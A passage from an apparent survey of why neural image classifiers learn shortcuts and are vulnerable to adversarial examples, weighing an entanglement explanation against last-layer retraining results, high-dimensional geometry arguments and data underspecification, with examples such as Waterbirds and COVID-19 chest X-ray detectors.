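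In networks trained on images, the neglected feature was usually weakened but still present. Hermann and Lampinen generated images that varied in shape, texture and colour, and made two of these properties predict the label equally well. After training, colour was always much easier to recover than shape or texture, and shape was much easier to recover than texture. The order was the same in untrained networks, where a readout could already recover colour perfectly from some layers. Training sometimes made the neglected feature harder to recover than it had been before, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

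A readout can succeed on an untrained network because random weights sometimes preserve a feature. Success alone therefore does not show that a network learned the feature.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, used the same kind of test as a remedy, replacing each network's readout with one fitted on a small balanced set. One of their tasks was Waterbirds, in which the network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds in composite pictures. In the training set, 4,555 birds appear on the usual background for their type and only 240 on the other.

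They report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever combination of label and spurious feature the network handles worst.

| Task | Spurious feature | Worst-group accuracy, original readout | Worst-group accuracy, new readout | Average accuracy, original and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1%, 94.2% |
| Hair colour in CelebA portraits | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3%, 91.3% |
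| Logical relation between sentences in MultiNLI | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8%, 82.1% |
| Toxic comments in CivilComments | Mentions of social groups | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1%, 87.2% |

The new readout did about as well as Group DRO, a leading method that trains the whole network to reduce its loss on the group where it does worst. The improvement was especially large on the portraits, and it came entirely from the readout because the earlier layers did not change. Most of the original failure on these two image tasks came from how the readout weighted the features.

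Kirichenko and colleagues found further support for this by training a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird had its usual background. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test pictures, but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. They also found that the network's class scores for a whole picture were close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, as one would expect from a mixed decision of the form $\alpha c+\beta b$.

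However, all of these networks were pretrained. The image networks started with weights trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, so they might have kept a feature that they would never have learned from Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch, on pictures that joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a second, harder image. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training pictures, a new readout recovered the harder feature almost as well as a network trained on that feature alone.

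When the digit always predicted the label, the original networks had 0% worst-group accuracy. A new readout could still recover the harder feature if the second image was another digit or a piece of clothing, but it did much worse with cars and trucks, the combination Shah and colleagues had used. In the most extreme examples of simplicity bias, the core feature therefore seems to be at least partly absent or badly mixed with other features. A few training examples where the digit doesn't match the label, or a smaller difference in complexity between the two features, can be enough for the network to encode the core feature.

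### Limits of the remedy

A new readout cannot correct everything. ImageNet classifiers tend to rely on texture, while people rely on shape. When Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a new readout on pictures with altered textures, the share of decisions that followed shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on the same pictures raised it to 81.4%, so the earlier layers must account for a large part of the difference. Kirichenko and colleagues also cite later work that found the best layers to retrain depend on how the data has changed.

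The method also needs balanced data, so someone has to know what the spurious feature is, although later variants reduce this requirement. LaBonte and Muthukumar add that the method relies on the assumption that networks learn both features, which still has no theoretical justification. Their theorem describes conditions under which a network barely learns the core feature.

### Decodable does not mean factored

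These results challenge the second premise of the entanglement reading, that the representation mixes variables people would separate. If a linear readout can tell birds from backgrounds, the network seems to have separated them already. They also count against the first premise, because the failure largely disappears without any change to the representation.

Defenders of the entanglement reading can reply that a feature can be decodable without being factored. In a factored representation, each variable can be read or changed without disturbing the others. A readout fitted on balanced data needs only one direction that responds to the bird and not to the background. In the example above, such a readout was 99.4% accurate even though the directions for the two features were only 30 degrees apart. Moving the activations along the bird direction would therefore also change the reading along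 the background direction. High accuracy after retraining thus doesn't rule out substantial overlap between the features.

There is some evidence that the neglected feature plays a minor role in the representation even when a readout can recover it. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) looked for pairs of Waterbirds pictures with similar representations. The pairs they show mostly share a background, even when the birds look very different. This was true of a network trained on Waterbirds and of CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. Hermann and Lampinen similarly found that networks trained to report both an easy and a difficult feature had representations much like those of networks trained on the easy one alone.

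But a feature can dominate a representation without being mixed with the others. If background varies ten times as much as bird type, pictures with the same background will have similar activations even if the two directions are perpendicular. None of these studies ran the test needed to show mixing, which is to find the direction for each feature, change the bird while keeping the background the same, and check whether the background reading changes.

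The reply keeps the second premise from being refuted, but it gives little support to the third, that mixing causes the failures. Fitting a new readout nearly doubles worst-group accuracy on the portraits without changing any overlap between the features, so the overlap cannot have been enough to cause most of those errors. It might have made the original training more likely to favor the shortcut, or it might explain the errors that remain. The sentence-relation task is a better place to look for an effect of overlap, since the network still misclassified a quarter of the worst group there, though the task may simply be harder.

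### Networks that ignore decisive changes

A network that neglects a feature also does not react when that feature changes. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, call this excessive invariance and treat it as the counterpart of ordinary adversarial vulnerability. In an invariance-based adversarial example, the input changes enough that a person sees a different object, but the network's output stays the same.

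To construct such examples, Jacobsen and colleagues built an image classifier that can run backwards. It turns each picture into an equally long list of numbers and can recover the picture exactly from that list. A small part of the list serves as the class scores, and the rest doesn't affect the decision. They combined the class scores of one picture with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second picture, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 ImageNet classes as the first. The classifier was about as accurate as a ResNet18, and a slower search produced similar images for an ordinary ResNet152.

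Some invariance is unavoidable because a thousand class scores cannot record everything in a photograph, but these scores leave out a surprising amount of the visible object. The network's outputs that the scores did not use also contained information about the class, and a new classifier trained on them did even better than the original scores. The core feature was therefore present but ignored. Because an invertible network cannot lose information, this result does not show that ordinary networks would keep the feature.

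Jacobsen and colleagues blame cross-entropy loss, which rewards a network for predicting the label but not for using every feature that could predict it. They tested this by adding cues to handwritten digits. In one version, the position of a single pixel revealed the class. An ordinary ResNet made no errors on the training data, but misclassified 73.8% of the test digits when the pixel was missing. In another version, each class had its own background texture, and the error rose to 87.8% when they assigned the textures at random.

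They then trained the invertible network with an added penalty whenever a second classifier could predict the label from the unused numbers, which forces information about the class into the scores. The error fell from 57.1% to 34.7% without the pixel, and from 73.7% to 60.0% with random textures. The training pictures were the same in both conditions, so the choice of loss caused part of the failure.

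The pixel experiment links shortcut learning and adversarial vulnerability more closely than most. The network had learned a shortcut, so removing one pixel made it misread a digit that any person would recognise. A network could behave this way while encoding the pixel and the digit separately. A network that resists small changes may still not rely on the digit, since Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, found that classifiers trained to withstand small perturbations were more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than undefended ones.

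## High-dimensional geometry as a rival explanation

The explanations so far depend on which features a network uses and how it combines them. But even a CIFAR-10 image, which is small, has 3,072 pixel values, and spaces with that many dimensions have properties that could make almost any classifier fragile, however it organises its features. If those properties were enough to produce adversarial examples, the examples would not be evidence of entanglement.

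### Small changes that add up

Take a linear classifier that scores an input by $w\cdot x$, with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$. An attacker who may change each input by $\varepsilon$ can give every change the same sign as its weight. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that the score then moves by

$$\varepsilon\, m\, n ,$$

which grows with the number of inputs although no single change gets any larger. Changes with random signs mostly cancel. If all the weights have size $m$, their typical total is only $\varepsilon m\sqrt n$, so an aligned perturbation has $\sqrt n$ times the effect of a random one. For 3,072 pixel values the ratio is about 55. With weights of size 0.01 and changes of 8/255, the aligned perturbation moves the score by 0.96 and the random one by about 0.017.

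This explains why networks tolerate noise of the same size as an attack that defeats them, and why training on noise is a poor defence. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained their digit classifier with random changes of $\pm\varepsilon$ to each pixel, its error rate on FGSM examples was still 86.2%, compared with 89.4% without the noise.

The argument extends to deep networks only as far as they behave like linear functions. Goodfellow and colleagues think they do, because designers choose components such as ReLU, whose near-linearity makes them easy to train. A deep network could in principle avoid the problem by keeping its output constant around each training point, which a linear classifier cannot do without giving every point the same score. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, object that linearity does not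 explain why many-step attacks work so much better than FGSM, since one step is already the best attack on a linear function.

The arithmetic also leaves out the evidence for the right class. The factor of 55 compares an attack with noise, but whether the label changes depends on how the attack compares with that evidence, which can also add up over pixels. In Nakkiran's task with all-black and all-white pictures, a linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, however many pixels there are. Small changes that add up over many inputs make a classifier fragile when it relies on evidence that is weak in each input, as in the model with ten thousand weak features.

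### Concentration on a sphere

A second geometric argument applies to classifiers of any shape. On a high-dimensional sphere, nearly all the surface lies close to any given equator, an effect called concentration of measure. Each coordinate of a random point on a sphere of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt n$, which is 0.018 for $n=3{,}072$.

Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of such a sphere. The arrangement that keeps the errors as far as possible from everything else is a single round cap at one pole. A bell curve leaves 1% of its area beyond 2.33 standard deviations, so the cap has to begin at a height of

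$$\frac{2.33}{\sqrt{3072}}\approx 0.042$$

above the equator. A typical point sits near the equator and is therefore only about 0.04 from an error, while two random points are about 1.41 apart. Any other arrangement of the errors brings them closer still, on average. For comparison, changing every pixel of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives a perturbation about 6% as long as a picture whose pixel values are around 0.5.

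Better accuracy helps slowly. If the classifier were wrong on one point in 10 million, the distance would rise from 0.042 to only 0.094.

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz et al., 2018) proved a bound of this form and tested it on an artificial task. The inputs lay on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the network had to classify which sphere each point was on. After training on 50 million points, a network with two hidden layers made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. An attack that moved points only along their own sphere, so that the true class could not change, still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the same attack found no errors.

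They also trained a simpler network whose decision boundary is an ellipsoid,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500}\alpha_i z_i^2=1 ,$$

where the $z_i$ are the input's coordinates after a rotation. It makes no errors at all if every $\alpha_i$ lies between $1/1.3^2\approx 0.59$ and 1. After training on a million points, most of the 500 coefficients were outside that range, yet the network again made no mistakes on 20 million random points. A random point has a little of every coordinate, so coefficients that are too large offset those that are too small. An attacker moves the point towards the directions in which the coefficients are wrong.

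This network is a less clear alternative to entanglement than it seems. The class depends only on distance from the centre, but a network with unequal coefficients gives different scores to points at the same distance in different directions. Its decision therefore mixes distance with direction, so it is mixed in the sense used earlier, even though no feature directions overlap. Concentration explains why this mixing causes no visible errors on random points and why an attacker can exploit it with a small perturbation.

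The geometry also does not force the network to make errors in the first place. With unlimited training data, the ellipsoid network learned 500 correct coefficients and had no adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another way to avoid errors, which uses the distances between points. Two points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, and two on the outer sphere about 1.84. Linking every pair closer than a threshold slightly above 1.41 joins the inner points into one dense group and leaves the outer points isolated. With a modest amount of data, features built from these links give a classifier that is nearly perfect on both ordinary and attacked points.

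### From spheres to pictures

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved similar results for pictures, treated as points in a cube with pixel values between 0 and 1. Let $U_c$ be the highest density that class $c$ reaches anywhere in the cube, where 1 is the density of a uniform distribution. If a classifier assigns class $c$ to no more than half of the cube, then a random picture of that class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within an $\ell_2$ distance of $\varepsilon$, with probability at least

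$$1-U_c\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

The fraction is about $10^{-12}$ for $\varepsilon=2$, which is slightly more than the Euclidean length of a change of 8/255 to every CIFAR-10 pixel value. A class spread evenly over the whole cube would be almost entirely vulnerable. But the theorem guarantees nothing once $U_c$ exceeds about a trillion, and in 3,072 dimensions a class spread evenly over a smaller cube with sides of 0.99 already has a density of 26 trillion. Photographs occupy a far smaller part of the cube, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. The cube theorem is also weak for the $\ell_\infty$ attacks used in most experiments, and Shafahi and colleagues found examples showing that a better proof could not strengthen it much.

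Shafahi and colleagues also argued that dimension itself is not the cause. They replaced each pixel of a handwritten digit with a 2 × 2 block of identical pixels, which quadruples the number of dimensions but leaves the best possible classifier exactly as robust, relative to the picture's length as a vector. Ordinary training gave less robust classifiers on the enlarged digits, so that loss of robustness came from training. Classifiers were also much easier to defend on enlarged digits with 3,136 pixels than on CIFAR-10 pictures with 3,072 values. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this difference to the complexity of the pictures, meaning how many ways the members of a class can vary.

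Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, avoided the cube by assuming that a smooth function $g$ generates the pictures from $d$ independent latent variables, each following a standard bell curve. If moving the latent variables by some distance changes the picture by at most $L$ times that distance, and no class covers more than half of the pictures, then for any classifier whatever,

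$$\Pr\big[\text{a change of length } \eta \text{ alters the label}\big]\;\ge\;1-\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\;e^{-\eta^2/2L^2}.$$

A change of length $2L$ is therefore enough for at least 83% of pictures. After scaling, a typical picture has a length of at least $\sqrt{d-1}$, so the change is small relative to the picture when $d$ is large and $g$ is smooth. The paper also proves that two classifiers that rarely disagree must share adversarial perturbations on most pictures, which would account for some transfer without reference to features.

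The theorem gives an upper bound on robustness, and a classifier can fall far below it. A flat boundary through the space of latent variables reaches the bound if $g$ stretches distances equally everywhere. Fawzi and colleagues compared this boundary with a classifier that alternates its labels from cell to cell, like a checkerboard. The geometry is the same for both, but in a space of 100 latent variables, a move of distance 0.05 can change the label of at least 99% of inputs for the checkerboard and about 4% for the flat boundary.

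That comparison suggests that recovering the latent variables, which Fawzi and colleagues describe as meaningful factors such as lighting, may make a network more robust. But the network wouldn't need to separate them along the axes people would name. Rotating the latent variables together leaves a flat boundary flat and every distance unchanged, so a code that mixed lighting with shape in each coordinate could reach the same upper limit on robustness.

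### Measuring the ceiling for real pictures

Fawzi and colleagues estimated the upper limit on robustness for CIFAR-10 using a generator with 100 latent variables. They then searched for the smallest change that altered each network's label. For a quarter of the images, the change needed was no larger than the fraction of the image's norm shown below.

| Permitted change | Ceiling for any classifier | Wide ResNet | Wide ResNet with adversarial training |
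|---|---|---|---|
| Any change to the pixels | 10% | 0.02% | 0.20% |
| Only changes that $g$ can generate | 10% | 0.59% | 0.83% |

The ordinary network was about 500 times more fragile than the geometry required, and the adversarially trained one about 50 times. The true upper limit on robustness may be lower than calculated, because the estimate of the generator's smoothness is conservative, but the limit would have to be far lower to explain the gap.

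In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) searched image datasets for a set of pictures that could serve as a classifier's errors and would grow as little as possible when expanded by the amount an attacker may change a picture. They clustered the pictures, covered the dense clusters with boxes, and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. On CIFAR-10, a region holding 14.2% of the test pictures grew to only 29.2% when expanded to include every picture within 8/255 of it. By comparison, the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained misclassified 12.7% of clean pictures and about 53% of attacked ones. The gap was small on handwritten digits, where the expanded region held 8.3% of the pictures and the best-known robust network misclassified 10.7% under attack.

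In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) cut the space with a single flat surface and found error regions that grow even less. They estimate that concentration permits robust accuracy above 93% on CIFAR-10, up from about 82% with the earlier method and well above what any trained network has reached.

But these estimates consider possible error regions while ignoring which class each picture belongs to. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, illustrated the problem with two round clusters, one for each class. The error region that grows most slowly lies on the far side of one cluster, where inputs are easiest to classify and no sensible learner would make its mistakes. Real classifiers err mostly on ambiguous pictures that people also label inconsistently.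 When Zhang and Evans allowed only error regions with that much ambiguity, the estimated ceiling on robustness fell considerably. Ambiguous pictures may therefore account for part of the gap that the other estimates left unexplained, but this does not restore concentration as the main cause.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, concludes that concentration alone probably does not explain practical adversarial examples. The measurements support that conclusion. Concentration explains why rare errors can lie so close to ordinary inputs, but something about the networks or their training must explain why there are so many more errors than the geometry requires.

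### Boundaries that lie close to the data

Other geometric accounts concern where training puts the decision boundary. Tanay and Griffin proposed in 2016 that the boundary tilts until it runs almost alongside the data, close to the training points in directions in which pictures hardly vary. A measurement by Gilmer and colleagues illustrates the idea, although they made it for another purpose. They cut the space of handwritten digits with a flat surface perpendicular to a direction of high variation, placed so that 1% of the digits lay beyond it. A typical digit was about 6.5 from this surface. When they cut across a direction of low variation instead, only 0.01% of the digits lay beyond the surface, but the average distance to it was 0.084. An ordinary convolutional network with 0.7% errors had an average distance of 1.3.

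In 2021, Shamir and colleagues added an account of training, the dimpled manifold model. In this model, natural images lie on a thin sheet within the space of all images. Training first brings the network's decision boundary close to the sheet, then makes shallow dents in the boundary so that one class ends up just above it and the other just below. The shortest path from an image across the boundary is then nearly perpendicular to the sheet, which would explain why adversarial perturbations look meaningless.

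Perturbations that leave the sheet seem to be the easiest for an attacker to find. In the table above, the ordinary network was about thirty times more fragile when the attacker could leave the set of generated pictures. Fawzi and colleagues proved that a classifier can avoid most of this extra fragility by giving each input the label of the nearest generated picture. This keeps at least half of the robustness the classifier has on the sheet. But leaving the sheet cannot be the whole explanation, because the attacks on the two spheres never left the data, and Stutz and colleagues also found adversarial examples among realistic pictures.

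Neither account covers hidden layers, and the two may not compete with the entanglement reading. A classifier whose boundary tilts towards directions of low variation gives large weights to faint patterns, as in the earlier example of a coordinate with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.02. Such a classifier could keep every pattern separate or blend them all.

### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

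A network may also be fragile because it is too small. Bubeck and Sellke proved a result in 2021 that they call a universal law of robustness. It concerns the Lipschitz constant, which is the most that a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. If a model with $p$ parameters fits $N$ examples in $d$ dimensions more closely than the noise in their labels warrants, its Lipschitz constant must be at least of the order of

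$$\sqrt{\frac{N d}{p}} .$$

A smooth fit to $N$ training examples with $d$ dimensions each needs about $Nd$ parameters, while an ordinary fit needs only about $N$. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 dimensions each, so $Nd$ is about 154 million, while a ResNet18 has roughly 11 million parameters. The actual requirement may be lower, since images vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways.

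The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had made a similar guess in 2018, quoted in the forum post *Ironing Out the Squiggles*. He expected that classifying every small perturbation correctly would take a larger network than classifying most of them, and that adversarial training would probably work with enough capacity and data.

The superposition explanation also attributes fragility to networks being too small, so both explanations predict that larger networks can be more robust. But the law says only that enough parameters are necessary for a smooth fit, not that they are sufficient. Frei and colleagues prove that, for merged clusters, gradient flow finds a fragile network at any width, so a network can have enough parameters for a smooth fit and still not learn one.

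*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) extends the concentration argument to convolutional networks with random weights. These networks have not learned any features, so entangled learned features cannot explain their adversarial examples. However, they are also useless as classifiers, and it is less surprising that a small change can flip a random label than a correct one.

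### Human and monkey vision

If geometry made every accurate classifier vulnerable to small perturbations, people would be vulnerable too. Fawzi and colleagues accept this and conclude that either small perturbations exist that would fool a person, or natural images do not come from a smooth generator with many latent variables. Perturbations that fool ordinary networks usually have no visible effect on people, which seems to favour the second option.

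However, the comparison is unfair to the networks. An attacker can use a network's gradient to design perturbations against it, but nobody can do that with a person, so people are tested only on perturbations designed for networks. Elsayed and colleagues found in 2018 that perturbations designed to fool several networks at once also shifted people's answers when the pictures appeared for less than a tenth of a second. Longer viewing presumably lets people correct a first impression, which a network that processes the picture in a single pass cannot do.

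Attacks computed on robust networks work on people at longer exposures. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, who adversarially trained image classifiers and then attacked them with perturbations of up to 30 in $\ell_2$ length. The altered pictures changed the judgments of people who saw them for up to 0.8 seconds, while random perturbations of the same length had no effect. A perturbation of length 30 is small compared with the distance between two ImageNet photographs, which is typically about 130, but it is about two and a half times as long as a change of 8/255 to every pixel value of such a photograph.

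In 2022, Guo and colleagues ran adversarial attacks on individual neurons in the visual system of monkeys and reported that the neurons were about as sensitive to small perturbations as the units of adversarially trained networks. Since monkeys recognise objects reliably, either later stages of the brain correct for this sensitivity or nobody has yet found the perturbations that would fool the whole animal.

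This evidence weakens the inference that human vision is exempt from the geometric limits, although people are still less fragile than ordinary networks. A perturbation of 30 is around 15% of the length of a picture with pixel values near 0.5, which is close to the 10% ceiling that Fawzi and colleagues estimated for CIFAR-10. The datasets differ, so the match may be a coincidence, but it is consistent with people being near the limit and ordinary networks being far below it.

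### Everything a network would call a cat

Salvatore and colleagues offer the most recent geometric account, and the closest to a claim about concepts. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs to which it assigns that class a probability above 0.9, including inputs that people can't recognize as anything. They hypothesize that this set fills so much of the input space that every picture lies close to the set for every class.

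Nobody can list such a set, so they sample it. Each run starts from a picture of uniform random noise, repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the probability of the chosen class, clips the values to the permitted range, and stops as soon as the probability passes 0.9. They then measure the dimension of the samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances $\lambda_j$ of the samples along their principal directions:

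$$d_{\text{PR}}=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}.$$

The first measure is 3 if the samples vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others. The second measure compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours to estimate the number of independent ways to move within the set. For sets of very high dimension, it gives only a lower bound.

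| Inputs | Total dimensions | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 pictures of one class | 3,072 | about 10 | about 20 |
| Inputs an ordinary WideResNet assigns to one class | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Inputs the most robust networks assign to one class | 3,072 | about 250 | about 150 |
| ImageNet photographs of one class | 150,528 | about 20 | not measured |
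| Inputs an ordinary ResNet-50 assigns to one class | 150,528 | over 130,000 | not measured |

CLIP gave similar results. Its sets for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters both had participation ratios above 135,000.

To connect dimension with fragility, Salvatore and colleagues model the set as an ellipsoid that extends in $d$ of the $D$ dimensions, with a random centre. The expected squared distance from a random input to the ellipsoid is roughly

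$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\Big\{0,\;\sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}}-R_{\text{eff}}\Big\}^2 ,$$

where $R_{\text{eff}}$ is the root mean square of its radii. Two random values between 0 and 1 differ by an average of 1/6 when squared, so each direction in which the ellipsoid is flat adds 1/6. The second term is the distance still to cover in the directions in which it extends. With $D=3{,}072$, the first term is about 509 for a 20-dimensional set and 2 for a 3,060-dimensional one. For large ellipsoids, they report that the total falls from about 500 to about 50.

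The formula supports a weaker conclusion than the one drawn from it. If a 3,060-dimensional ellipsoid has an effective radius of 1, the second term is about 466, and the set is nearly as far away as a 20-dimensional one. High dimension brings the set close only if the set is also large. Even a squared distance of 50 is well outside an attacker's reach, since changing every pixel value by 8/255 gives a squared length of 3.

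Salvatore and colleagues then tested their account on 18 CIFAR-10 networks whose robust accuracy ranged from 0% to more than 70%. They predicted that networks with lower-dimensional sets would be more robust, and that these sets would be farther from a random input. Both predictions held, and a smaller group of ImageNet networks showed the same trends. Nobody had trained these networks to reduce the dimension of their sets. Samples from most of the sets looked like noise, but in one of the most robust networks, the classes with the lowest dimensions produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer. These classes had participation ratios between 80 and 140.

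Part of this agreement may come from the sampling method. A fragile network passes 0.9 after a tiny change, so each sample is still almost identical to the noise image it started from. Uniform noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions, so the participation ratio of these samples must be close to 3,072, regardless of which other images would also pass 0.9. A robust network needs larger changes, which push the samples towards shared patterns and reduce the ratio. Low dimension, large distance and robustness would then go together because all three reflect how far the pixels have to move. Salvatore and colleagues also started from photographs and found distances that correlated strongly with those from noise, but they compared only the distances. A method that explored each set widely, instead of stopping at its edge, would test the dimension better.

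The comparison with people is also uneven, because it compares everything the network would accept with only the photographs that someone took. People would also accept a drawing of a cat, or a photograph of one with a little noise on every pixel, and noise alone adds variation in every direction. The participation ratio gives little weight to such slight variation, so a large gap would probably remain, but "10 to 20 dimensions" describes the photographs in a dataset better than it describes the human concept.

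### Rival or restatement

Salvatore and colleagues call the gap an "exponential misalignment" between human and machine concepts, which sounds much like the entanglement reading. But a perceptual manifold depends only on a network's inputs and outputs. Two networks that compute the same function have the same manifolds, even if one is neatly factored inside and the other is as disordered as the trained skull network. A linear classifier on raw pixels has no hidden representation that could be entangled, yet its manifolds would also have nearly full dimension, because it constrains only one direction in pixel space.

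Their finding therefore shows that networks accept a great many inputs that people would not, but not why. The cause could be overlapping feature directions, weak features that do predict the label, or a readout that never learned to reject noise. Salvatore and colleagues argue that weak features alone would not make the whole set of accepted inputs shrink in robust networks. That argument is much weaker if the sampling exaggerates the shrinkage.

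The older geometric results don't exclude entanglement either. They limit how far a boundary can be from the data, and entanglement is a proposed reason why a particular network falls short of that limit. In the earlier example with 100 clusters, the classifier that merged them had a boundary about seven times closer to the centres than the nearest-centre classifier did, although both classified the same high-dimensional data. Attacks on overlapping features also work mostly by accumulation.

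The geometric explanation does conflict with the premise that adversarial examples and shortcuts share a cause. Its arguments all concern short distances, but moving a cow from a meadow to a beach changes most of the pixels by a large amount, so concentration of measure cannot explain why a network relies on the grass. If concentration were the main cause of adversarial examples, the two failures would need separate explanations.

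## Data, labels and sampling as a rival explanation

The training pictures might explain why a network relies on grass to recognise cows, which high-dimensional geometry does not. If every cow in them stands on grass, nothing in the data counts against a network that learns to detect grass. The data may also contribute to adversarial examples, because a network may have too few training examples, or too many wrong labels, to learn a robust rule. In both cases the failure would start in the data rather than in the representation, contrary to the first premise of the entanglement reading.

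### When two cues always agree

Let $c(x)$ and $b(x)$ again be 1 for a cow and for grass, and −1 otherwise. Suppose both equal the label $y$ in every training picture, and consider the family of classifiers that go by the sign of

$$s_\alpha(x)=\alpha\,c(x)+(1-\alpha)\,b(x).$$

On every training picture $s_\alpha(x)=y$, whatever the value of $\alpha$, so all these classifiers have the same loss, for any loss function and any number of pictures. For a cow on a beach the score is $2\alpha-1$, so the classifier is right if $\alpha$ is above ½ and wrong if it is below. In statistical terms, the data do not identify $\alpha$. Only pictures in which the cues disagree, or a preference built into the learner, can determine its value.

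The tie exists however the network encodes the cues, so a shortcut learned from such data is not evidence of mixing.

Cues rarely agree perfectly, but near-perfect agreement has much the same effect. If they disagree in one picture in a thousand, a training set of 1,000 pictures has a 37% chance of containing no exceptions. A classifier that relies on the grass still scores about 99.9% on an ordinary test.

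### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) generalised the point to the whole training pipeline, meaning the model, the data and the procedure that fits the model to the data. A pipeline is underspecified if it could return many different classifiers with nearly the lowest possible error on new data from the training distribution. This does harm when those classifiers behave differently on other data, because nothing in the pipeline selects the ones that behave well.

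They distinguish this from a structural failure, in which the best classifier for the training distribution must use the spurious feature. Their example is a skin cancer detector that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks record a doctor's judgment, which may draw on information missing from the image, so ignoring them would lower accuracy on ordinary test data.

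D'Amour and colleagues distinguish structural conflict from underspecification by retraining a network several times and changing only something arbitrary, such as the random seed. They then compare the copies on a stress test, a set of inputs chosen to expose a particular weakness. A structural conflict should produce about the same defect in every copy, whereas underspecification should make the copies differ. They found such differences in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records, and networks that differed only in their random seed could learn different shortcuts.

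In the synthetic test with one simple coordinate and 49 complex ones, each sufficient by itself, networks consistently relied on the simple one. If the tie in the data fully explained the shortcut, they would often have split between the tied cues. The data made the shortcut possible, but a bias toward simple features determined which cue the networks used. This bias would also make the retraining test misleading. If every retrained copy breaks the tie in the same way, they all fail alike, and the failure looks structural even though a better, equally accurate classifier was available.

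*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) measures underspecification more directly, by counting how many distinct models one can train that all fit the data equally well. In the process, it recovers features that ordinary training misses. It also suggests that underspecification could unify shortcut learning and adversarial vulnerability. That would give the two failures a common cause, as the fourth premise requires, but the cause would be missing information rather than entanglement.

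### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, many groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a typical network and its training data. The 408 positive X-rays came from figures in scientific papers and from websites, and the 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital. Any systematic difference between the sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly. Signs of disease in the lungs could not predict it any better, so relying on them instead would not have lowered the training loss further.

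DeGrave and colleagues measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a network ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The network had an AUC of about 0.99 on new X-rays from the sources it had trained on. The researchers also built a second dataset from one region of Spain. When they trained on one dataset and tested on the other, in both directions, the AUCs were 0.70 and 0.76. Guessing gives 0.5, so the networks lost roughly half of their advantage over chance.

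Simpler models did no better on the other dataset, and the gap did not close when the researchers counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it. X-rays carry small letters that mark the left or right side of the body, and the style of these letters differed between the sources. When the researchers replaced the marker in one negative X-ray with one from a positive X-ray, the network's odds of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to even. Only about 4 in 1,000 swaps of random patches had as large an effect. Moving the shoulders in another negative X-ray to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive ones, multiplied the odds by about 700.

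These edits show that the network's decision depended on both markers and lungs, but not whether it encoded them along overlapping directions. In the Physics World article *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, Janizek said that changing the architecture had a limited effect, while changing the data had "a very sizable impact". DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study supply both positive and negative cases.

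Collecting data from several hospitals isn't enough to prevent shortcut learning if their rates of disease differ. Zech and colleagues, in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on X-rays from two hospital systems. Its AUC was 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.805 and 0.733 within the individual systems and 0.815 at a third. Ranking patients only by their hospital system's pneumonia rate gave an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled set. The failure comes from the structure of the pooled data, in which the hospital predicts the diagnosis.

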